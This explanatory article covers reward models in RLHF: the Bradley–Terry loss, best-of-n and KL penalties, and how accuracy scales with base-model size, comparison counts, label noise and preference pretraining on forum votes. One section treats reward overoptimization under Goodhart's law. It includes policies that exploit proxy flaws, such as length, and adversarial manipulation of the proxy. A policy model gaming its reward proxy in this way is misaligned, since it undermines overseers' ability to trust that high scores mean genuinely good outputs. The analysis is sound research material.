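# How Pretrained Model Size Changes Reward-Model Sample Efficiency and Overoptimization

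## Reward models, comparisons and overoptimization

Developers make a reward model by fine-tuning a base model, a language model pretrained to predict text, to score responses. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and a higher number means that a human judge would be more likely to prefer the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure behind ChatGPT, and to pick one answer out of many. Base models range from a few million to many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Their size affects how many human judgments the reward model needs and how far developers can optimize against its scores before the scores stop being a useful guide to human preferences.

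### Few labels, many episodes

Reward models exist because experts have limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its developers would reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the developers use signals that are faster to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

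The paper calls the general setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent observes its reward on a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task), but its performance on all of them counts. A predictor trained on the labeled episodes can estimate the reward for the others, with less weight given to the estimates than to true labels. Discarding the unlabeled episodes instead would make learning very slow.

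The reliability of those estimates depends on which episodes the expert labels. If the expert labels a random sample, the unlabeled episodes will look much like the labeled ones, and the predictor only has to interpolate. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a harder case, in which developers can evaluate the reward in a small set of settings but the agent must succeed in a larger set where they cannot. The same difficulty arises when an expert only has time to grade short reports but the system also writes long ones.

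For language models, an episode is usually one response to one prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), each episode was one summary of a Reddit post, and the reward model scored only the finished summary. The labels were comparisons in which a labeler read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one.

### From comparisons to a score

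A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. The last layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The head usually takes the hidden state at the last token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), because by then the network has processed the whole prompt and response.

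For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head needs only about 4,096 weights, compared with billions in the layers below. Stiennon and colleagues initialized these weights randomly, so the score carries no information about quality before fine-tuning. At the start, the reward model can use only what the other layers learned in pretraining, which differs between large and small base models.

Comparisons contain no scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge picks item A over item B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If we write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, the probability becomes

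$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge would pick A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

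$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\right).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison, because it gives each response a 50% chance of being picked. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) still used this loss and the same sort of head, on base models of up to 72 billion parameters.

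Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the predicted probability at 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, shows that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the likelihood of the comparisons unchanged. The labels therefore support a ranking of responses to the same prompt, but they do not establish that a 1.5 on one prompt is as good as a 1.5 on another. Any such agreement has to come from the way the network generalizes, which matters to anyone who wants to grade a single unlabeled episode. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which sets the overall level but not the level for each post.

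The rule is also only an assumption about judges, who may be inconsistent in ways that no single score can capture. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need exact probabilities because it only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best response from a batch, but reinforcement learning averages scores over many responses, so the gaps between scores matter too.

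### Putting the scores to work

The policy is the system whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but every answer takes n responses' worth of computation.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in one update. After many rounds, a single response from the policy should score well without being selected from several.

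Either method moves the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure the move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi_0$ for the initial policy and $\pi$ for the optimized one. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y)-\log \pi_0(y)\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If 1% of the initial policy's responses were jokes, and the optimized policy produces only those jokes in the same proportions as before, each has become 100 times likelier and the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. People often call it "KL distance", though Lambert points out that it is not a true distance. Swapping the two policies generally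 gives a different number.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports its results in terms of *d*, the square root of this divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For n = 1,000, *d* is about 2.4.

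In reinforcement learning, developers can charge the policy for the distance it travels. Stiennon and colleagues optimized the score minus a penalty,

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ sets the price. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training.

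KL measures how far the policy moved, but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues note that changes unrelated to the reward can produce a large KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behavior a great deal. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, though it works well for comparisons within one method.

### Why a proxy fails under pressure

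The score is a stand-in for what people actually care about, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Ordinarily, the cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its developers reward it for using bleach, it can earn just as much reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

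The proxy reward is the reward model score being optimized. The gold reward is whatever the experimenter treats as the truth, which in the best-known experiments is the score of another reward model. Overoptimization means that further optimization of the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues discuss it using Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms, which differ in how much damage they can do.

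The mildest is noise, or regressional Goodhart. Let the proxy reward equal the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Pick a response whose proxy reward is 2 points above average. On average half of that lead is luck, so the expected gold reward is only 1 point above average. In general the share that survives is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

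The result is disappointing but not harmful, because expected gold reward still rises with proxy reward, no matter how high the proxy reward gets. If the gold reward starts to fall, the cause must be something other than this well-behaved noise.

One likely cause of overoptimization is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy outside the region that the comparisons covered. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one among the labeled responses. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct on that data. The policy then writes ever longer answers, and the scores keep rising even after length stops helping. Length can also lead to causal Goodhart, because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues did not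 expect the models they used to be capable of this.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. In Lambert's account, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward only approximates the goal. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy. On either view, held-out comparisons will detect ordinary overfitting but may miss overoptimization, because they test the reward model on responses that people collected, and the optimized policy may produce quite different ones.

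### What a good reward model is good at

"Is this reward model any good?" can mean three things, and evidence on one of them often passes for evidence on the others.

**Held-out accuracy** measures how often a reward model agrees with the judge on unseen comparisons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally defines it as the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with half a point for a tie. Sample efficiency means how few comparisons a reward model needs, usually to reach a given held-out accuracy or loss. Both metrics take little compute, which partly explains their popularity. However, accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between the two scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that this matters in reinforcement learning, because a perfectly accurate reward model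 can be a worse teacher than a less accurate one if its scores barely vary across the responses that the policy produces.

How much optimization a reward model can withstand is measured by how high the gold reward climbs and how far from the initial policy it starts to fall. Held-out accuracy can miss this problem. Suppose a flaw occurs in one response out of 1,000 and earns a hugely inflated score. In a test set of 5,000 comparisons, about ten will contain a flawed response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, however, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has the flaw, and that candidate wins. Best-of-n selects for responses that the reward model overrates, even when they are too rare to affect average accuracy much. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) accordingly warns against judging reward models by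 accuracy alone, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) repeats the point for more recent work.

A reward model can misjudge episodes unlike the labeled ones even when no policy has been optimized against it. For example, a reward model trained on short reports may have to score long ones. Unlike selection, this change in task need not favor responses that the reward model gets wrong, but the labels still don't cover the longer reports. Even within familiar prompts, the choice of responses to compare matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rejected responses may come from the current policy, an earlier version, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers, and that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. A reward model that has only seen good answers paired with sloppy ones has not been trained to distinguish a sound argument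 from a polished but wrong one.

A larger base model may help with one of these and not with another. Suppose the judges favor confident prose. A reward model built on a larger base model might learn that bias from fewer comparisons and reproduce it more exactly. Its held-out accuracy would rise because the held-out labels share the bias, and a policy trained on its scores would still learn to sound confident. On unfamiliar episodes, the labels don't determine which scoring rule to apply, since "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that looks correct to a hurried reader" can fit the same comparisons equally well. What the base model learned in pretraining then strongly influences which rule the reward model adopts. A larger base model could make the rule the expert had in mind more likely, but high held-out accuracy is not evidence that it did.

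## How accuracy grows with model size and the number of comparisons

Reward models agree with judges more often when they start from a larger base model and when they train on more comparisons. Two early studies measured both effects on human labels. In each, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with every doubling of model size or of the number of comparisons, but the gain from a larger base model differed between the studies.

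### Two early fits

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from base models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the number of comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. The base models span about 6.3 doublings and the datasets span three, so size accounts for roughly 11 points across the experiment and data for roughly 3. The full dataset took thousands of labeler hours to collect, but using all of it instead of an eighth raised accuracy slightly less than quadrupling the base model's parameters did.

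Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the same effects at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before.

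On the mixture of both kinds of conversation, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size and of dataset size. The trend was steadier on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and for those Bai and colleagues give a rough formula:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log p+0.015\log q,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters in units of 100 billion and $q$ is the number of comparisons in units of 80,000. For a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%.

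Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning papers, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point and doubling the model size adds about 0.5. With base 10, the gains would be about 0.5 and 0.2 points. With the natural logarithm, the two studies' estimates of the gain from more data are nearly the same, and most of the difference between their results is in the gain from a larger model.

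The studies also differ in method. Bai and colleagues trained each reward model for a single pass over the data and tracked its accuracy during training, so its accuracy after 10,000 comparisons serves as an estimate for a model trained on only 10,000. This saves a great deal of computation, but they did not tune the training for each dataset size. They also used preference pretraining before training on the crowdworkers' labels, whereas Stiennon and colleagues started from models fine-tuned to write summaries.

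### What a larger model is worth in labels

Bai and colleagues pose the practical question of whether to invest in a larger dataset or in larger models. Both fits have the form

$$\text{accuracy}=c+a\log P+b\log D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. (The units that Bai and colleagues chose affect only the constant $c$.) This form makes it possible to convert parameters into comparisons. Doubling the parameters adds $a\log 2$. Multiplying the number of comparisons by $k$ adds $b\log k$. The two gains are equal when

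$$k=2^{a/b}.$$

For the summaries, $a/b$ is 1.8/1.1, so doubling the model's size improves accuracy as much as using about 3.1 times as many comparisons. For the helpfulness data, $a/b$ is 0.007/0.015, so doubling the model's size improves accuracy only as much as using about 1.4 times as many.

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this result. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10, for example, rescales the gain from parameters and the gain from comparisons by the same factor, about 2.3, so their ratio stays the same. The gains per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues report can therefore go into the formula without conversion.

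The gap between the fits widens quickly as the model grows:

| Increase in base model size | Equivalent increase in comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues | Equivalent increase in comparisons, Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 times | 30 times | 2.6 times |

Suppose a team reaches an acceptable accuracy with a 1-billion-parameter base model and 60,000 comparisons. With 2 billion parameters, it would need about 19,000 comparisons according to the summarization fit and about 43,000 according to the helpfulness fit. With 8 billion parameters, the summarization fit gives only 2,000 comparisons. That is far below the smallest dataset in the experiment, so the estimate depends on the straight line continuing outside the range of Stiennon and colleagues' data.

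Rounding in the published coefficients cannot explain the disagreement. Even if each coefficient is off by half a unit in its last digit, the summarization figure stays between 2.9 and 3.4 and the helpfulness figure between 1.3 and 1.4. The uncertainty in the fits themselves is probably larger. The studies also used different tasks, judges and base models, so there is no reason to expect one exchange rate to hold everywhere.

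A developer pays for a comparison once, but a larger reward model costs more every time it scores a response, so the exchange rate between model size and comparisons doesn't show their relative cost. If experts are scarce and computation is cheap, a larger base model can be worth the money even at the lower rate.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

The helpfulness formula cannot hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With natural logarithms, the formula reaches 100% for a 100-billion-parameter model at about ten trillion comparisons. Accuracy must fall below the formula's prediction long before then because judges disagree. If 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, a reward model can match at most 70% of the labels on that pair, which it does by always picking A.

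Judges often disagree in these datasets. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to compare summaries of posts from the same Reddit collection. The annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on a selected sample. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers.

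The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which two judges agree. Suppose that 80% of judges prefer A on every pair. Two randomly chosen judges both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A reward model that has learned the majority view always picks A, so it matches a random judge 80% of the time.

More generally, if two judges from the same pool agree with probability $g$, the best possible accuracy lies between

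$$g\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}.$$

When judges agree 70% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is between 70% and about 82%. It is 70% if judges are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 82% if they split 82 to 18 on every pair. A developer can't tell which of these situations applies from the agreement rate alone.

Stiennon and colleagues report that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, began to approach the accuracy of a single human. It may still have had room to improve, because a single human is not the best possible predictor of other humans' judgments. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 test comparisons and found that their largest reward model matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. Averaging over many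 crowdworkers could produce this result, but the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

The ceiling also depends on which comparisons go into the test. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison for which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference. Dropping these close calls raises measured accuracy even if the reward model learns nothing more. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a web-browsing question-answering system, instead treated ties as labels of 50% for each answer in reward modeling. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses had high scores. Good responses can be harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

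Near the ceiling, each doubling of the data must add less accuracy than the last. If the ceiling is 80% and each doubling removes a tenth of the remaining gap, a small reward model at 62% gains 1.8 points from the next doubling, while a larger one at 72% gains only 0.8. The larger model is still far more sample-efficient, because the small one would need almost eight doublings, or about 200 times its current number of comparisons, to reach 72%.

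### Does a larger model learn more from each comparison?

The early fits cannot show whether the slope of the learning curve changes with model size, because they add a term for size to a term for data. In such a formula, doubling the data adds the same number of accuracy points at every model size. A larger model is still more sample-efficient, because it starts at a higher accuracy. To find out whether the slope changes, researchers have to compare learning curves at several sizes.

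Gao and colleagues trained reward models from base models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using up to 90,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled each comparison, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. These labels contain no disagreement, so a perfect copy of the gold reward model would reach 100% accuracy.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss only slightly better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models did not pass the threshold substantially earlier. If this result holds generally, it limits how much a bigger base model can help someone with very few labels. Gao and colleagues warn that it may not, because it contradicts other findings inside OpenAI, where they worked, and could be an artifact of their setup.

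One possible explanation is that 2,000 comparisons provide too few training steps for the randomly initialized scalar head. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, and the gold reward after optimization did not change. A single pass over four times as many comparisons took the same number of steps and gave substantially better results. This suggests that the number of distinct comparisons, rather than the number of steps, limited the reward models' performance.

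Loss can hide early gains in accuracy. Take a reward model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly but gives the two responses scores only 0.2 apart. Its average loss is about 0.68, barely below the chance level of 0.69, so on a plot of loss it would appear to have learned almost nothing. But Gao and colleagues saw the same threshold in the gold reward after optimization, which suggests that poor rankings, and not only small gaps between scores, kept the loss near chance.

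Scheurer and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold is not universal. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter base model as a reward model on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 human comparisons of summaries, then used it to choose the best of 64 summaries. Human evaluators compared the chosen summaries with ones written by people. At every dataset size, including 100 comparisons, selection with the reward model beat both sampling a single summary and every method that fine-tuned the policy alone.

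The training method Scheurer and colleagues used may explain much of the difference. They asked the language model whether the text was an excellent summary, trained it to answer "Yes" for the preferred summary and "No" for the other, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They found this more accurate than the usual method, which adds a scalar head with random weights. A model learns something about excellent summaries and about answering yes-or-no questions during pretraining, so the score can be useful from the beginning. Their task was also narrower than the range of instructions in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

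A reward model can also do well with few labels by learning a crude rule. In a separate test on revised summaries, Scheurer and colleagues found that choosing the longest one beat a random choice 65% of the time. From a hundred comparisons, a model could learn that judges like longer summaries but little about accuracy or coverage. Scheurer and colleagues trained only one size of reward model, so their results show that 2,000 comparisons are not always necessary, but not whether a smaller base model would have needed more than 100.

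### Flatter curves on other datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reached the opposite conclusion about the slope. On all four public datasets they used, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter base model gained less accuracy from each doubling of the data than those built on base models with 350 million or 1 billion parameters. The datasets were the public release of Anthropic's conversations; UltraFeedback, in which a language model supplied the preferences; a collection of votes from the Chatbot Arena website; and SafeRLHF, which concerns safety.

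The dataset also made a large difference. SafeRLHF had the highest average gains, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling, depending on the base model. Reward models needed at least half of the SafeRLHF data to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while 10% to 25% of the Anthropic data was enough. The datasets kept the same order across model sizes even though the curves became flatter. A small pilot on the actual task is therefore a better guide to whether more labels will help than another dataset's slope.

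These percentages make saturation look more complete than it is, because a reward model that guesses at random already gets 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and the reward model is still missing more than a sixth of its improvement over chance. If accuracy rises by about one point per doubling, closing that gap could take several more doublings.

Shen and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of model size. Their small models were OPT and TinyLlama, and their large ones were two versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. These families differ in pretraining data and methods as well as size. One of the Llama 2 versions had also been trained by reinforcement learning with part of the Anthropic data. But the 7-billion-parameter models also had flatter curves on datasets released after that version, so this overlap cannot fully explain the flatter curves.

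Shen and colleagues found that the reward model's size also affected how much the choice of training comparisons mattered. They selected pairs whose two responses differed clearly in content, as measured by a separate text-similarity model. The 350-million-parameter model was often more accurate when trained on these pairs than on the same number of random pairs. For models with a billion parameters or more, the choice made little difference. Plausibly, the smaller model needed obvious contrasts, while the larger ones could also learn from subtle ones.

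### Why the learning curves disagree

Distance from the ceiling could explain why Gao and colleagues found steeper curves and Shen and colleagues found flatter ones. Suppose again that the ceiling is 80%, and that each doubling closes 15% of the remaining gap for a large model and 10% for a small one. If the large model is at 60% and the small one at 58%, the next doubling adds 3.0 points to the large model and 2.2 to the small one. Later, when they are at 76% and 68%, a doubling adds 0.6 points to the large model and 1.2 to the small one, so the large model's curve is now the flatter of the two.

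Gao and colleagues used labels with no disagreement, which left their reward models a lot of room to improve. Shen and colleagues started from larger base models and mostly used noisier labels, so their reward models may have had less room to improve. This explanation fits the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, Gao and colleagues measured loss, which can keep falling as the reward model becomes more confident in choices it already gets right, while Shen and colleagues measured accuracy.

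Besides its effect on the ceiling, label noise increases the number of comparisons a reward model needs. If a fraction $f$ of the labels flip at random, the majority's lead shrinks by a factor of $1-2f$. With 30% of labels flipped, a preference of 90 to 10 becomes 66 to 34. The majority still favors the same response, so a reward model with enough data can still learn the right ranking. But the lead is only 0.4 times as large, and distinguishing a slight preference from an even split takes about $1/0.4^2$, or six, times as many labels. A reward model can therefore look inefficient because its labels are noisy.

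When Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped 30% of the labels, most reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, although their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. Larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. On the Anthropic data, the 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% of its peak accuracy, the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 78.9%, and the chat version of Llama 2 kept 92.7%. These percentages again look better than they are, because random guessing would be 50% accurate. If the peak was 70%, a reward model that kept 78.9% of it would be about 55% accurate.

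The source of the responses may also affect how accuracy grows with model size. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the summarization comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, they found a fairly sharp change in behavior between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and they could not describe the results with a simple formula. They suggested that the change might be related to the source of the summaries, a model with about 6 billion parameters.

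That break casts some doubt on the higher exchange rate of 3.1. Stiennon and colleagues' base models ran from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which includes the whole range where Bai and colleagues saw the break. If accuracy also jumped somewhere in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, their average of 1.8 points per doubling includes that jump, and a developer moving from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters might gain much less. The two groups prepared their base models differently, so the break may not have occurred in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. Even so, it is safest to apply the 3.1 figure only to the model sizes and dataset they tested.

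When trained on mixed data, small reward models also lose more accuracy on one quality as they learn another. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together and varied the weight on harmlessness. Raising that weight tenfold increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. If experts judge several qualities at once, a larger base model may therefore make better use of the same labels, in ways that a fit to helpfulness data alone would not show.

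### More comparisons and larger models since 2024

Later work shows that the number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor guide to its value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected almost all of the popular public preference datasets and trained a reward model on each one, then on all of them together. None of these models matched one trained on the paper's own curated mixture. Shen and colleagues had earlier found that more data from the same source often failed to improve scores on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety, and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF also gave better scores than training on 140,000 from the Anthropic data.

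Adding comparisons can still help when the dataset is already large. Shen and colleagues point to Meta's work on Llama 2, where accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons. The $D$ in a scaling formula has a stable meaning only while the new comparisons resemble the old ones and the test data matches both. Adding a different dataset changes the mixture as well as the amount of data, so the next doubling may improve accuracy more or less than the last.

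Even within one dataset, comparisons can overlap because several come from the same prompt or conversation. A typical conversation in the Anthropic data supplied about four comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) took 300 from every prompt, so its smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts and its largest, with 300,000, covered 1,000. A reward model can learn a lot about one prompt from 300 comparisons but little about other prompts. The study trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a single formula for the reward gained by optimization fitted well at all three sizes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the result does not show how quickly modern base models learn from human judges.

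The larger of two finished reward models does not always perform better. *RM-R1* (2025) points out that in two families of reward models with scalar heads, InternLM2 and Skywork, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. These results do not contradict a controlled learning curve, because finished models can also differ in their training data and settings.

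*RM-R1* found a clearer benefit from size in reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. It applied the same training procedure to versions of Qwen-2.5, a language model from Alibaba, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher on average across three benchmarks and also improved by a larger percentage during training, which supports the idea that larger models can gain more from the same procedure. However, the study tested only three sizes and measured scores before and after training rather than at several dataset sizes, so the results don't show how many human comparisons the extra parameters would replace.

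## What pretraining on cheap preference data adds at each model size

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers can first train a language model on millions of free human judgments from the internet, such as readers' votes on answers and comments or Wikipedia editors' reversals of vandalism. They then fine-tune the model on a few thousand expert comparisons. The extra first stage, called preference pretraining, has often helped large base models more than small ones, especially when expert labels were scarce.

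### Learning from votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested preference pretraining on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They built comparisons from three public sources:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million comparisons between two answers to the same question. An answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted it.
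- Reddit supplied 1.1 million comparisons between two comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better.
- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million comparisons between a section of a page before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism.

The rounding keeps small differences in popularity out of the data. Answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a comparison unless the asker accepted one of them.

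Askell and colleagues got better results by turning each comparison into two than by training the model directly to score the better text above the worse one. They made two copies of the better text, one beginning with the word "GOOD" and one with "BAD", and trained the model to score the "GOOD" copy higher. For the worse text, they trained it to score the "BAD" copy higher. The model then has to judge whether a text is good or bad, but not exactly where it ranks. After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the direct comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, the advantage was about 2 points.

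They suspected that a detailed ranking learned from one community gets in the way when the experts rank things differently, because the model has to unlearn it. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained models on scrambled versions of it. The more scrambled the ranking, the more comparisons the model later needed to learn the correct one. With enough scrambling, pretraining was worse than none. Labels that only marked whether a symbol was in the top half did about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking, so such labels are safer for a developer who doesn't know how closely forum voters agree with the experts.

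Pretraining on comparisons alone helped when there were few expert comparisons, but with more of them the model did worse than one that had skipped this pretraining. Askell and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to predict the better text token by token. Their explanation is that comparisons alone teach the model trivial cues such as length, while predicting text forces it to use more substantial features. Extra text prediction without comparisons did about as well as no preference pretraining, so more text alone doesn't explain the benefit.

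The researchers then fine-tuned the models on seven small datasets: Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, a test of common sense, and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 comparisons, preference pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, it still helped the large models, but less.

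Preference pretraining makes a larger base model more useful when very few labels are available. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which did not use preference pretraining, larger models passed the 2,000-comparison threshold barely sooner than small ones. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the 500-comparison result suggests that large models can learn some of what they need from votes before they see any expert labels.

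### Fifteen million comparisons from Stack Exchange

Wang and colleagues scaled up this stage using versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. To find the best source of votes, they first trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. Training on Quora gave a RewardBench score of 69.0%, Reddit 77.0%, and Stack Exchange 84.4%. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, even though most of RewardBench has nothing to do with mathematics.

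Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons and trained each model on them once. They say they follow the "binary" approach of Askell and colleagues, but they describe comparing two answers directly, which transferred less well in that earlier study. Their results may therefore understate how much pretraining on this data can help.

Without any fine-tuning on expert labels, the loss on three of the 12 test sets fell steadily during training at every model size. These three sets pair a good response with one that has a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a drift off topic.

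Six other sets have checkable answers, in programming, mathematics, science and following exact instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on basic programming and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder programming problems and on graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently on all six. A plausible reason is that votes on Stack Exchange partly reflect whether an answer is correct, and a model can learn to prefer correct answers only if it can recognize them. A smaller model that can't recognize them would have to fit the votes using other features of the answers.

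The experiment tested only three sizes, so it can't show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the ability appears, or whether it appears suddenly as model size increases. The largest model's training loss did drop abruptly after about 12.6 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but they observed only one such drop, in one run.

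### Why opinions did not follow the trend

The last three test sets record opinions: votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and judgments by GPT-4. On these sets, the loss soon leveled off or rose at every model size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

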